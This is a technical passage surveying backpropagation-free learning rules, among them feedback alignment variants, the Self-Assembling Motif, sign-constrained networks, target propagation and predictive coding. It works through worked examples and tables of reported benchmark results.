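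*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large-scale test. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand. ResNet-32 is a convolutional network, and ViT-Tiny is a small transformer for images. The table gives the percentage of test images each method classified correctly.

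| Network and task | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 60.6 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet | 69.2 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 73.6 | 0.7 | 66.3 |

The ImageNet figures make the alternatives look better than they are, because Lin and colleagues divided each of those networks into three modules and ran ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Direct feedback only had to reach the modules. Even so, the transformer barely beat random guessing.

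Lin and colleagues blame the fixed matrix, which applies the same factors to every example when it turns output errors into hidden errors. Under backpropagation, these factors depend on the slopes of all the later units, so they differ from one example to the next. The nonlinear version therefore gives each hidden layer a small helper network, which learns to predict the correct answer from that layer's activity. The helper's derivatives then convert the output error into hidden errors. Both the nonlinearity and the learning improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-32 in four modules, it was 72.7% with a fixed matrix, 73.8% with a learned matrix, 76.0% with a fixed nonlinear helper and 85.4% with a helper that learned.

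Lin and colleagues estimate that the helpers cut the time for ResNet-32's backward computation from 3.45 milliseconds to 0.78, assuming that all the layers can work in parallel. The helpers are more useful for engineering than as an account of synapses, because finding their derivatives still requires weight transport, though on a smaller scale.

Boeshertz and colleagues trace the failure in deep networks to a lack of variety in the updates. They found that 100 successive updates to one layer covered close to 100 independent directions under backpropagation, but only 12 under feedback alignment. With so few directions, the forward weights may never align with the return weights. They then tried Muon, an optimiser that gives every direction within an update the same size. In a network with four convolutional layers, Muon raised feedback alignment's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 69.8%,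 and it helped backpropagation much less. Adding random noise to the updates didn't produce the gain. On ImageNet, with an older convolutional network, AlexNet, normalising the activities raised accuracy from 0.1% (chance) to 11.3%, and adding Muon raised it to 20.2%.

Some improvements of this kind are not specific to random feedback. Safaai, Reddy and Sabatini (2026), in *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry*, rescaled the updates so that the most variable inputs no longer dominated them. This improved direct feedback alignment on CIFAR-10 for the same training time, but it helped backpropagation too. The rescaling also needs statistics from the whole layer, and Safaai and colleagues state that it is not local to the synapse. Muon is not local either, because adjusting one weight's update requires the updates of the other weights in its layer.

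### Can a network look trained when it isn't?

Researchers usually judge feedback alignment by accuracy and gradient alignment. Hao and colleagues found a case where both measures looked acceptable even though the hidden blocks had learned nothing useful. They trained a residual network, in which each block adds its output to a running total, on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained a copy in which the blocks kept their random starting weights and only the layers around them learned.

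| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Average cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7 | about 1 |
| Blocks left random | 34.9 | |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5 | 0.48 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7 | 0.19 |

Training the blocks with direct feedback gave worse results than not training them. The average cosine did not reveal this because the agreement was concentrated at one end of the network. In a four-block version, the cosine under feedback alignment was 0.95 in the block nearest the output and 0.01 in the block nearest the input. Under direct feedback, the agreement was at the input end.

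Some of the cosines were also meaningless. The direct feedback rule didn't limit the size of a block's output, and the running total grew about a millionfold. The network's last step scales that total back down, so the true gradient in the deeper blocks shrank until it was too small for the software to compare properly.

Hao and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, whereas Lin and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each, so better tuning might fix some of these networks. But the comparison with random blocks takes little work, and without it a positive cosine is weak evidence that the deep layers have learned.

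### Return weights that learn

If fixed return weights are the problem, the return weights could learn too. Kolen and Pollack published a simple method in 1994. At every step, the forward and return connections between two units change by the same amount and also lose the same small fraction of their strength. The equal changes don't affect the difference between the two connections, so the decay shrinks that difference toward zero.

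In the chain, the forward weight of 2 and the return weight of −0.3 differ by 2.3. Both weights change by −η times the output's error signal times the hidden activity, and both of these numbers are available at each connection. If each weight also loses 1% per step, the gap shrinks to 0.84 after 100 steps and 0.015 after 500, without either connection reading the other's strength. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors* that the rule provably converges to exact gradient descent. However, it requires two physically separate synapses to make identical changes and decay at identical rates. It is also harder to apply when errors skip layers, because a direct connection from the output has no single forward weight to match. In Lin and colleagues' tests with ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, a direct version of the rule scored 63.9%, compared with 72.7%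 for fixed random feedback.

In weight mirrors, which Akrout and colleagues proposed in 2019, the return connections learn during a separate period when noise replaces the hidden units' normal activity. Suppose the chain's hidden unit flips at random between 1 and −1. The output flips between 2 and −2 in step with it, so the product of the two activities is always 2, which is the forward weight. A Hebbian rule at the return connection can use this product to learn that weight. In a larger layer, the other hidden units also affect the output, but their noise is independent and averages out. However, the separate period needs an outside switch, so the method isn't local in phase.

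The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes Spike-based Alignment Learning, which also relies on noise, in this case small random variations in spike timing. If the connection from neuron A to neuron B is stronger than the one from B to A, A makes B fire more often than B makes A fire. Both synapses have access to both neurons' spikes, so each can detect the imbalance and adjust until it disappears.

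The Bern researchers and their partners in Heidelberg and Okinawa tested the rule in networks ranging from brain-like models to image recognisers. It aligned the connections in every case, and networks using it recognised images much better than networks that couldn't correct the mismatch. Backpropagation was still the most accurate. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the group, says the goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers. The rule may matter more for chips that imitate neurons, because the chips' components differ slightly from one another and their properties drift with age. Like the Kolen-Pollack rule, it corrects connections in pairs and needs both connections in each pair to exist.

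### The Self-Assembling Motif

A group at MIT set out to do without such pairs. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues presented a first version in *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit* (2024), and *PNAS* published the finished paper on 9 October 2026. An MIT experiment in which neurons in mouse cortex received individually tailored teaching signals helped motivate the design.

The Self-Assembling Motif, described in detail in a February 2026 manuscript, has two streams of units. The forward stream turns the input into an output. The feedback stream then starts from the output error and runs back down, layer by layer. A layer may have many more units in one stream than in the other, so forward units don't need to be paired with feedback units. Four sets of connections join the units, and all four start out random and change through learning.

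| Connections | From | To | The change multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | forward unit | forward unit, next layer up | the sender's activity and the signal that reaches the receiver from the feedback stream |
| R | feedback unit | feedback unit, next layer down | the sender's activity and the signal that reaches the receiver from the forward stream |
| Q | forward unit | feedback unit, same layer | the activities of the two units |
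| P | feedback unit | forward unit, same layer | the activities of the two units |

Every weight also decays slightly at each step. For the forward weights, the whole rule is

ΔW = η × (signal from the feedback stream) × (sender's activity) − γW

where γ sets the rate of decay, and a forward unit that is silent doesn't change its incoming weights. This is a three-factor rule with a vectorized signal.

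The chain can learn its return path if one feedback unit is added beside its hidden unit. The output error passes through R to the feedback unit and then through P to the hidden unit, so P × R acts as the return weight. P and Q join the same two units and receive the same changes, so decay makes them equal, as in the Kolen-Pollack rule. R receives Q times the change that the second forward weight, w₂, receives, so it settles at Q × w₂. The return weight is then P² × w₂. If P and Q have both settled at −0.6, the hidden unit's error signal is 0.36 × −2 = −0.72. This is smaller in size than the −2 that backpropagation would give, but it has the same sign, as it would for any nonzero P, because P² is then positive.

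The manuscript's theorem extends this to whole layers. The square becomes a matrix H, equal to P times its own transpose, and the forward weights change by H times the gradient descent step, minus the decay. This is preconditioned gradient descent, in which H stretches the step in some directions and shrinks it in others. Since H is positive definite, the step before decay still points downhill. H also changes as P learns, so the circuit in effect adjusts its own learning rates.

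The proof assumes that each layer has at least as many feedback units as forward units, that P and Q have full rank (meaning that they don't collapse any direction of the signals passing through them), and that P and Q have almost stopped changing. The last two conditions are hard to reconcile. On any single example, the change in Q is one list of activities multiplied by another, minus the decay. If that change is exactly zero, Q has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. The conditions could hold together roughly, or on average over many examples, but the proof states them for individual examples. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the connections between the streams are stationary, and they leave the full dynamics to future work.

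### How well the motif learns

The February manuscript compares the motif with other methods on seven sets of images. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Self-Assembling Motif | 51.91 |
| Gradient descent with backpropagation | 50.36 |
| Weight mirrors | 49.35 |
| Kolen-Pollack rule | 48.16 |
| Feedback alignment | 47.85 |

The motif also slightly outperformed backpropagation on five of the other six datasets, and fell 0.05 points behind on the sixth, a set of chest X-rays. These small leads don't show that it is a better learning method, because Liao and colleagues chose the best of 64 combinations of its four learning rates, an option that ordinary gradient descent doesn't have. The motif also did best when its feedback stream had five to eight times as many parameters as the forward stream.

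All of these networks are weak by current standards. The MIT networks are small and fully connected, and even with backpropagation they classify only about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would score 10%. In Lin and colleagues' tests, backpropagation reached 81.4% with a network of only two convolutional layers and two ordinary ones, and 92.2% with ResNet-32. Even random return weights come within three points of backpropagation in the MIT networks, which leaves little room for the motif to improve on them. These results don't cover the hard case for this family of methods, which is a deep network on a large task.

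Liao and colleagues also tested the circuit with parts of it frozen. When only the forward weights learned, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40%, no better than that of a network without any nonlinearity. Letting P learn as well raised it to roughly 46%, the largest gain from any single addition. The circuit matched backpropagation only when all four sets of connections could change.

In another test, all the units in each layer received the same error value, such as the average or overall size of the feedback signals, instead of individual signals. Liao and colleagues write that this "substantially degrades learning", but they don't report the accuracy. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that large networks learn poorly from a single broadcast error. However, the overall size can never be negative, so using it removes the sign of the error as well as the differences between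 units.

The MIT group argues that a model of learning in the brain should be judged mainly by how far it can organise itself, including the machinery that adjusts its connections, rather than by its accuracy. "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect," Qianli Liao says in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026). That is a reasonable test, and the motif does better on it than methods that start with matched pathways, but its designers still supply the layers, the two streams, the fixed link that feeds in the output error, and the ratio between the four learning rates. P usually needs a rate about four times that of the forward weights. The feedback stream also runs only after the forward stream has finished, so the forward units have to hold their activity in the meantime.

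### Neurons that only excite or only inhibit

The methods so far let a unit have positive weights to some targets and negative weights to others. Real neurons mostly can't do this. By Dale's principle, a neuron releases the same transmitter at all its synapses, and modellers usually take this to mean that it either excites all its targets or inhibits them all.

In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) build the restriction into Error Diffusion, a learning rule that Kaneko first proposed for tasks with two possible answers. Each layer has an excitatory and an inhibitory stream, and no weight can be negative. Connections within a stream excite, and connections between the streams inhibit.

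This arrangement fixes the sign of each unit's effect on the network's answer, which other methods have to learn. The answer is the excitatory output minus the inhibitory one. Any route from an excitatory unit to the excitatory output crosses between the streams an even number of times, so its minus signs cancel. A route to the inhibitory output crosses an odd number of times, but that output is subtracted, which cancels the remaining minus sign. An excitatory unit can therefore only raise the answer, and an inhibitory unit can only lower it. The output error, with its sign reversed for the inhibitory stream, is enough to determine which way every unit should move, without any return weights.

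A network that chooses among ten answers has ten errors, one for each output. Yamada and colleagues assign these errors to the hidden units in rotation, so the first unit learns from the first error, the second from the second, and the eleventh from the first again. Each unit gets the right sign for one output but no information about its effect on the other nine.

Error Diffusion reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. Direct feedback alignment, which doesn't have the sign restriction, reached 97.6% and 69.1%. Error Diffusion needed several adjustments to reach these accuracies. One of them subtracts the average error for each category across a batch of examples, because nine of the ten errors for any picture push the outputs down. Without this correction, accuracy fell to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.3 points on handwritten digits, so testing on digits alone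 would have made the correction seem unnecessary.

Error Diffusion had mixed results in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. It scored 5,494 at controlling a simulated running animal, compared with 3,520 for backpropagation and 5,581 for direct feedback alignment. On a simulated humanoid, it averaged 6,670, compared with 8,478 for backpropagation, with large differences between runs. In Craftax, an open-ended exploration game, it scored 20.9, close to the 19.8 for direct feedback alignment and well short of the 27.0 for backpropagation.

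The gap on CIFAR-10 could come from the sign restriction, the crude division of the errors, or both. Error Diffusion also used about four times as many parameters as an unrestricted network of the same width, and 37% of its weights ended at the lowest value allowed. Yamada and colleagues can't tell whether the network lacked capacity or good error signals.

*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It represents every activity and every error as the difference between two channels that can't go below zero, with fixed excitatory and inhibitory connections. If the forward and return weights match, its learning rule makes exactly the same weight changes as backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a small fully connected network scored 56.5% with this rule and 56.4% with backpropagation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, a convolutional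 version scored 42.3%, while an ordinary network with as many channels, trained by backpropagation, scored 37.1%.

The sign restriction therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least in networks of this size with twice the channels, but mismatched return weights lower it considerably. Abel and Ullman's rule makes matching changes to the forward and return weights, so it doesn't bring them into agreement if they start out different. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed when the two sets of weights started close together, but it fell to 41.7% when they started far apart.

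## Target propagation: giving each layer a value to reach

Target propagation sends each layer a target, which is a desired value for its activity, and the layer adjusts its own incoming weights to get closer to it. Feedback alignment and related methods send errors backwards instead, and much of their difficulty lies in getting return weights that suit the forward ones. Yann LeCun introduced the idea of target propagation in 1986. Most current versions follow a 2014 proposal by Yoshua Bengio, in which every layer has a learned, approximate inverse.

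For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network forward and keep the activities aₗ of every layer l.
2. Set a target for the output by moving the output a step β in the direction that lowers the loss. With half the squared error as the loss, a step of 1 lands exactly on the desired output.
3. Pass the target back one layer at a time, using tₗ₋₁ = Gₗ(tₗ). Here Gₗ is the approximate inverse of layer l. It takes an activity of layer l and returns the activity of the layer below that would have produced it.
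4. Change each weight to reduce the squared distance between a unit's activity and its target: Δwⱼᵢ = η (tⱼ − aⱼ) f′(zⱼ) aᵢ.

Once a unit has its target, the last step needs only the unit's own activity and slope and the activity coming in.

### Dividing where backpropagation multiplies

In the chain, the output is 1 and its target is 2. The second weight is 2, so the inverse of that layer divides the output target by 2, giving a hidden target of 1. The hidden activity is 0.5, so the correction is +0.5. Backpropagation's error signal of −2 corresponds to a correction of +2. With a step size of 0.1, target propagation raises the weights to 0.55 and 2.05 and the output to about 1.13, compared with 1.435 under backpropagation.

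The +0.5 correction is the distance the hidden activity must move to reach 1, which gives an output of exactly 2 when multiplied by the second weight. The +2 correction is the rate at which the loss falls as the hidden activity rises. Moving the hidden activity by 2 would make the output overshoot to 5, so backpropagation depends on a small step size.

In a full layer, backpropagation multiplies the errors by the transpose of the weight matrix, while target propagation multiplies them by its inverse. Suppose a second chain with an output weight of 0.5 sits beside the first, and both outputs are 1 too low. Backpropagation gives the two hidden units corrections of 2 and 0.5, while target propagation gives them 0.5 and 2. Backpropagation makes the larger change to the unit that has more effect on its output. Target propagation makes the larger change to the other unit, because that unit has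 to change more to correct the same error.

The angle between these corrections is about 62°, so they still partly agree. Lee, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Difference Target Propagation* (2014) that with perfect inverses and a small enough step, the angle between the two methods' weight changes stays below 90°, so the loss falls. Their bound weakens as the layers stretch some directions much more than others. If a linear layer's matrix only rotates or reflects, its inverse equals its transpose, so the two methods give the layer the same correction.

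### Correcting an imperfect inverse

A learned inverse is never perfect. Suppose the chain's inverse correctly multiplies by 0.5 but also adds 0.3. It then turns the output's target of 2 into 1.3 instead of 1. Even when the weights reach 1 and 2 and the output is right, the inverse still returns 1.3, so the first weight keeps rising. In deeper networks, such errors accumulate as targets pass down through the layers, as *Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width* (2024) points out.

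The network can measure the mistake, because it knows which hidden activity produced its actual output. Given the actual output of 1, the faulty inverse returns 0.8, and the true hidden activity is 0.5. The difference, 0.3, is the reconstruction error. Difference target propagation subtracts it from the target:

tₗ₋₁ = Gₗ(tₗ) − [Gₗ(aₗ) − aₗ₋₁]

In the chain this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, the correct target. Moving one term across shows why it works:

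tₗ₋₁ − aₗ₋₁ = Gₗ(tₗ) − Gₗ(aₗ)

Any constant error in the inverse appears in both terms on the right and cancels. When a layer has reached its target, the right-hand side is zero, so the layer below is also at its target. Lee and colleagues consider this condition essential for stable training, because otherwise the lower layers keep changing after the upper ones have reached an optimum, and the loss may rise again.

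An error in the inverse's slope doesn't cancel. If the inverse multiplies by 0.6 instead of 0.5, the correction is 0.6, but it still shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. Lee and colleagues prove that a rough inverse is enough to bring the next layer closer to its target if the gap is small. In the chain, any slope between 0 and 1 brings it closer.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network with seven hidden layers trained by this method had an error rate of 1.94%, compared with 1.86% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with three hidden layers classified 50.7% of images correctly, compared with 53.7% for backpropagation. The gap on MNIST depended on the activation function. When the network used the common function that sets negative inputs to zero, the method's error rose to 3.15%, while backpropagation's fell to 1.62%.

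Target propagation also worked where the ordinary gradient is zero. Lee and colleagues built a network whose first hidden layer sent only ones and zeros to the next. The step function that produces these values has zero slope almost everywhere, so exact backpropagation sends no error signal through it. Difference target propagation trained the layer below the step, though more slowly than the approximate gradient methods engineers use in such cases.

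### Learning the inverse, and what it costs

To train an inverse, the network adds small random noise to a layer's activity, sends the noisy activity forward through the next layer and back through the inverse, and compares the result with the noisy activity. The feedback weights then change to reduce the squared difference. If the chain's return connection has weight v, a hidden activity x comes back as 2vx. The squared difference is (1 − 2v)²x², which is smallest at v = 0.5. The return connection can learn this value from the output's activity and the mismatch at the hidden unit, without using the forward weight. The noise makes the inverse accurate in a region around the real activities. This is necessary because targets are values the network hasn't yet produced.

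This removes weight transport but adds other requirements. The inverse has to change as the forward weight changes. After one step of learning, for example, the second weight is 2.05 and the correct inverse falls to about 0.488. Training the inverse also takes separate periods in which one layer receives noise and the others don't, so the method isn't local in phase. The extra passes also add computation. As-Saquib, Abeer and colleagues (2025), in *Forward Target Propagation*, estimate that difference target propagation needs 49% more multiplications than backpropagation for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, and more than twice as many for several networks designed for small devices.

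Some layers have no inverse to learn. A classifier may have 1,000 units in its last hidden layer and only ten outputs, so many different hidden activities produce the same answer. Lee and colleagues avoided inverting the output layer by using the gradient of the loss to set the last hidden layer's target. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), which also tests target propagation on ImageNet, points out this shortcut. The gradient depends on the output weights, so using it makes the method less local by bringing back weight transport for one layer.

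### The link to Gauss-Newton optimisation

Gauss-Newton is an old method for minimising squared errors. It replaces a complicated function with a straight-line approximation at the current point, solves that simpler problem exactly, moves to the solution and repeats. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each adjustable quantity, and let e be the desired outputs minus the actual ones. Gradient descent moves in the direction Jᵀe, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Gauss-Newton moves by

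(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀe

If the adjustable quantity is the chain's hidden activity, J is 2 and e is 1. Gradient descent gives a correction of 2, and Gauss-Newton gives 2/4 = 0.5, the same correction as target propagation.

Where JᵀJ has no inverse, the method uses a pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change that fits the outputs as well as possible. In practice people also add a damping constant λ to the diagonal of JᵀJ to prevent huge steps. For the two chains side by side, each hidden correction is then w/(w² + λ), where w is the output weight:

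| Method | Correction where w = 2 | Correction where w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton, no damping | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gauss-Newton, λ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gauss-Newton, λ = 100 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Backpropagation | 2 | 0.5 |

With heavy damping, the corrections have nearly the same ratio as backpropagation's, and a larger step size would make up for their small size.

Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation* (2020) that target propagation computes Gauss-Newton targets for each layer when the network is invertible and further restrictions hold. Gradient descent then moves the weights towards those targets, so they describe the procedure as a hybrid of Gauss-Newton optimization and gradient descent.

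The same paper explains that the link doesn't hold in ordinary networks because the pseudo-inverse of a whole network is generally not the product of its layers' pseudo-inverses. For example, a unit might feed two others with weights of 1, where only one of those two affects the output, also with a weight of 1. To raise the output by 1, the first unit has to rise by 1. But when corrections are computed layer by layer, the output's pseudo-inverse gives the useful middle unit a correction of 1 and the other a correction of 0. The next pseudo-inverse averages the two, so the first unit gets a correction of only 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues show that with layer-by-layer inverses, part of each weight change goes in directions that don't affect the output.

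Their remedy is to send the noise all the way to the output before bringing it back, so that the feedback path learns to invert all the layers above a given one. They tried this with feedback passing through each layer and with direct connections from the output. The table gives the percentage of test images that fully connected networks misclassified. The right-hand column shows results when only the first of five hidden layers could learn, which tests whether useful signals reach that layer.

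| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, first layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Difference target propagation | 51.7 | 10.6 |
| New feedback training, layer by layer | 50.8 | 6.1 |
| New feedback training, direct | 50.4 | 6.4 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 51.3 | not applicable |

The new training clearly improves the signal that reaches the first layer, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is small. Fixed random feedback did about as well there as the original method with its learned inverses. The direct version did better in a small convolutional network, where it misclassified 24.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 24.4% for backpropagation and 30.0% for direct feedback alignment.

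Roulet and Harchaoui (2021), in *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion*, doubt that a resemblance to Gauss-Newton explains much of why target propagation works. The proof of that resemblance assumes an infinitely small step, but an optimiser has to take steps of a useful size, and their bound on the neglected terms can grow very quickly with the step. They also tested the explanation directly by calculating the inverses from the forward weights, with adjustable damping, instead of learning them. If target propagation worked because it resembled Gauss-Newton, it should have worked without damping, but they could not get it to converge that way.

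With damping, this version of target propagation did better than backpropagation on some long sequences. When recurrent networks had to report the order in which two marked symbols appeared among 120, target propagation reached 100% accuracy within 40,000 updates and backpropagation did not. It also learned faster when a network read MNIST digits one pixel at a time, reaching about 74% accuracy after 40,000 updates. But it did worse than backpropagation at averaging two marked numbers in a sequence, and it was less efficient on short sequences. Calculating the inverse from the forward weights requires weight transport, so these results concern optimisation and not locality.

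### Five assumptions and a 2026 algorithm

Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson (2026), in *Trust Your Targets*, list five assumptions behind the earlier proofs and replace each of them.

| Assumption | Why it fails in practice | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The step is infinitely small | People use Gauss-Newton for its large steps | A trust region, which allows larger steps as long as predicted improvements come true |
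| The loss is a squared error | Classifiers usually train on a different loss | The squared size of the loss's gradient at the output |
| One layer changes at a time | All layers change together | A measure of distance that shares the correction among layers |
| Every layer is invertible | Layers differ in width and discard information | A damped inverse |
| The network sees one example at a time | One weight change has to serve a whole batch | A limit to activity changes that a single weight change can produce |

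The chain shows why the layers have to share the correction. Raising the first weight to 1 would correct the output on its own, and so would raising the second to 4. If both weights make their full change, the output is 4, twice what it should be. If each makes half its change, the weights become 0.75 and 3 and the output is 2.25.

A batch of examples is harder to handle. Suppose two examples both have an input of 1, but their hidden targets are 1 and 0. No value of the first weight can meet both targets. The halfway value, 0.5, is the best compromise only if the two misses raise the loss equally, and in a nonlinear network they often don't. Castiglione and colleagues therefore weight each miss by its effect on the loss. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this weighting reduced the share of images the network got wrong from 14.6% to 10.9%.

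Conjugate Gradient Target Propagation still needs a backward pass at the start of each update, to compute how every layer's units affect the outputs for each example. The layers can then find their weight changes in parallel using conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving large systems of linear equations. This takes up to 100 rounds, each requiring about as much computation as two backward passes, so one update can require as much computation as about 201 backward passes.

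The comparison below uses fully connected networks. Adam is a standard optimiser for backpropagated gradients, and KFAC is an established method that also approximates Gauss-Newton steps. "Cost" is the number of backward passes, or their equivalent, needed to reach 13% error on Fashion-MNIST or 5% on MNIST.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST error (%) | Cost | MNIST error (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
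| Backpropagation with Adam | 11.1 | 25,700 | 1.9 | 7,300 |
| KFAC | 10.8 | 2,700 | 1.8 | 467 |
| Conjugate Gradient Target Propagation | 10.9 | 1,300 | 1.9 | 738 |

The new method needed about 7 updates on Fashion-MNIST, while Adam needed 25,667. Much of that gap comes from batch size, because the new method did best with large batches and Adam with small ones. When both used a tenth of the training images per update, the new method needed 7 updates and Adam needed 50. The cost column also counts a backward pass over a large batch the same as one over a small batch, which favours the new method.

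In a separate measurement, one update took roughly 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as an Adam update, on batches ten times as large, and used about 30 times the memory. Castiglione and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept. The derivation may prove more useful than the algorithm. Replacing each example's own curvature with the batch average yields exactly KFAC, which places target propagation in a well-studied family of optimisers.

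### Training the inverse to imitate backpropagation

Other groups have stopped training the feedback connections to approximate an inverse. Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets*, keep the difference formula but train these connections towards the transpose.

Their training rule uses noise in two places. Noise added to the hidden layer travels forward and back, and the rule rewards agreement between what returns and what went out. Separate noise added to the next layer only travels back, and the rule penalises the size of what arrives. In the chain, with a return weight of v, the average of the two terms is proportional to

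−2v + v²/2

This is smallest at v = 2, the forward weight, whereas the usual reconstruction rule gives v = 0.5. The method therefore belongs with weight mirrors, which also use noise to copy forward weights into return connections. Once the return weights match the forward weights and the output's target is close to its activity, the weight changes approximate those of backpropagation.

Ernoult and colleagues repeat this feedback training several times for every batch, so the return weights keep up with changes in the forward weights. Their convolutional networks reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the right category was among the network's top five predictions 60.6% of the time. These were the best results anyone had reported for difference target propagation, and they nearly matched backpropagation in the same networks.

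### Replacing the backward pass with a second forward pass

As-Saquib and colleagues' Forward Target Propagation needs only one feedback connection, from the output to the first hidden layer. A fixed random matrix B carries both the desired output y and the actual output a_L to that layer, and the difference sets its target:

t₁ = a₁ + f(By) − f(Ba_L)

The network then runs forward again from this target, using its ordinary weights. The later hidden layers' activities in this second pass become their targets. Each hidden layer changes its weights to reduce the gap between its original activity and its target, and the output layer learns directly from the loss.

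If B is 0.3 in the chain, the hidden target is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8. The correction of +0.3 is the same as feedback alignment gives with a return weight of 0.3. As-Saquib and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. With linear units, their rule equals an earlier method that sends the output error to the first hidden layer through random weights and then forward through the network. As in feedback alignment, the weight changes in the hidden layers start almost at right angles to those of backpropagation and move closer to them in direction during training.

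The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network and task | Backpropagation | Difference target propagation | Forward Target Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.3 | 96.5 | 98.0 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 33.8 | 23.5 | 26.8 |

Forward Target Propagation needs only 0.3% more multiplications than backpropagation for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy also held up better as layers were added than that of PEPITA, an earlier method with two forward passes that feeds the output error into the input. In fully connected networks with six layers, Forward Target Propagation scored 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and PEPITA scored 32.7%. Its shortfall of more than eight points against backpropagation in the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 is more serious, because backpropagation's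 own score of 64.9% is low for that task.

The method avoids a backward pass but relieves update locking only in part. Layers near the input can start on the next batch while later layers are still computing targets, but the second pass can't start until the first has produced an output. Each neuron also has to keep its first activity to compare with its second.

### A rewriting of backpropagation, or a different optimiser?

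The signal that target propagation sends backward makes it look like a rewriting of backpropagation. Roulet and Harchaoui show that, for small corrections, it performs the same backward sweep, with the slopes of the inverses in place of the forward slopes. LeCun's original targets were formally equivalent to backpropagation. Baldi and Sadowski also proved that the errors sent by backpropagation and the activities sent by target propagation can be converted into each other, so this is not a real difference between the methods.

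Even a true inverse may behave like a transpose in ordinary classifiers. Meulemans and colleagues show that the pseudo-inverse is close to a multiple of the transpose when the hidden layers are wide, the output layer is small and the slopes resemble random numbers. Ernoult and colleagues also got their strong image results with feedback that imitates backpropagation, but their networks were larger than those in most earlier tests, so the results can't be credited to the imitation alone.

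The case for treating target propagation as a different optimiser rests on examples where the inverse and the transpose differ. The two chains side by side receive opposite priorities, and no step size turns one set of corrections into the other. *Multiplicative learning from observation-prediction ratios* (2025) notes that difference target propagation doesn't generally recover backpropagation's gradients in deep networks and still lacks broad convergence guarantees. It has succeeded on binary signals and some long sequences, where backpropagation struggles. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that it assigns credit in a fundamentally different way.

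Both descriptions can be right, depending on what the feedback path has learned. Damping moves the corrections smoothly from the inverse to the transpose, and *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) reports a similar range between the two methods in networks that settle before they learn. In practice, the main advantages of target propagation have so far been achieved separately. Castiglione and colleagues got Gauss-Newton's fast progress per update, but only by computing exact slopes with a backward pass. Ernoult and colleagues trained the feedback path without copying any weights, but it learned to perform backpropagation.

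## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation: networks that settle before they learn

Target propagation computes each layer's target in a backward sweep. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation let the network settle instead. The training program fixes the output at the desired value, or pushes it towards that value, and every unit then adjusts its activity in response to its neighbours until the activities stop changing. The weights change only after the network has settled.

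### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which each area of cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and the area below sends back the prediction error. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) adapted the theory to learning from desired outputs. In their version, each layer predicts the next, from input to output.

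Every unit has two parts. A value node holds the unit's current value v, and an error node holds the difference between that value and the prediction from the layer before:

εⱼ = vⱼ − Σᵢ wⱼᵢ f(vᵢ)

For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. Fix the input and run the network forward. Every value equals its prediction, so all the errors are zero.
2. Fix the output at its desired value, which creates an error there.
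3. Let each hidden value change at the rate −εⱼ + f′(vⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ εₖ until it stops changing. The first term pulls the value towards the prediction it receives. The second pulls it towards a value that would predict the next layer better.
4. Change each weight by Δwⱼᵢ = η εⱼ f(vᵢ).

Settling and learning both reduce the energy, which is half the sum of the squared errors. These errors have the opposite sign to backpropagation's error signals.

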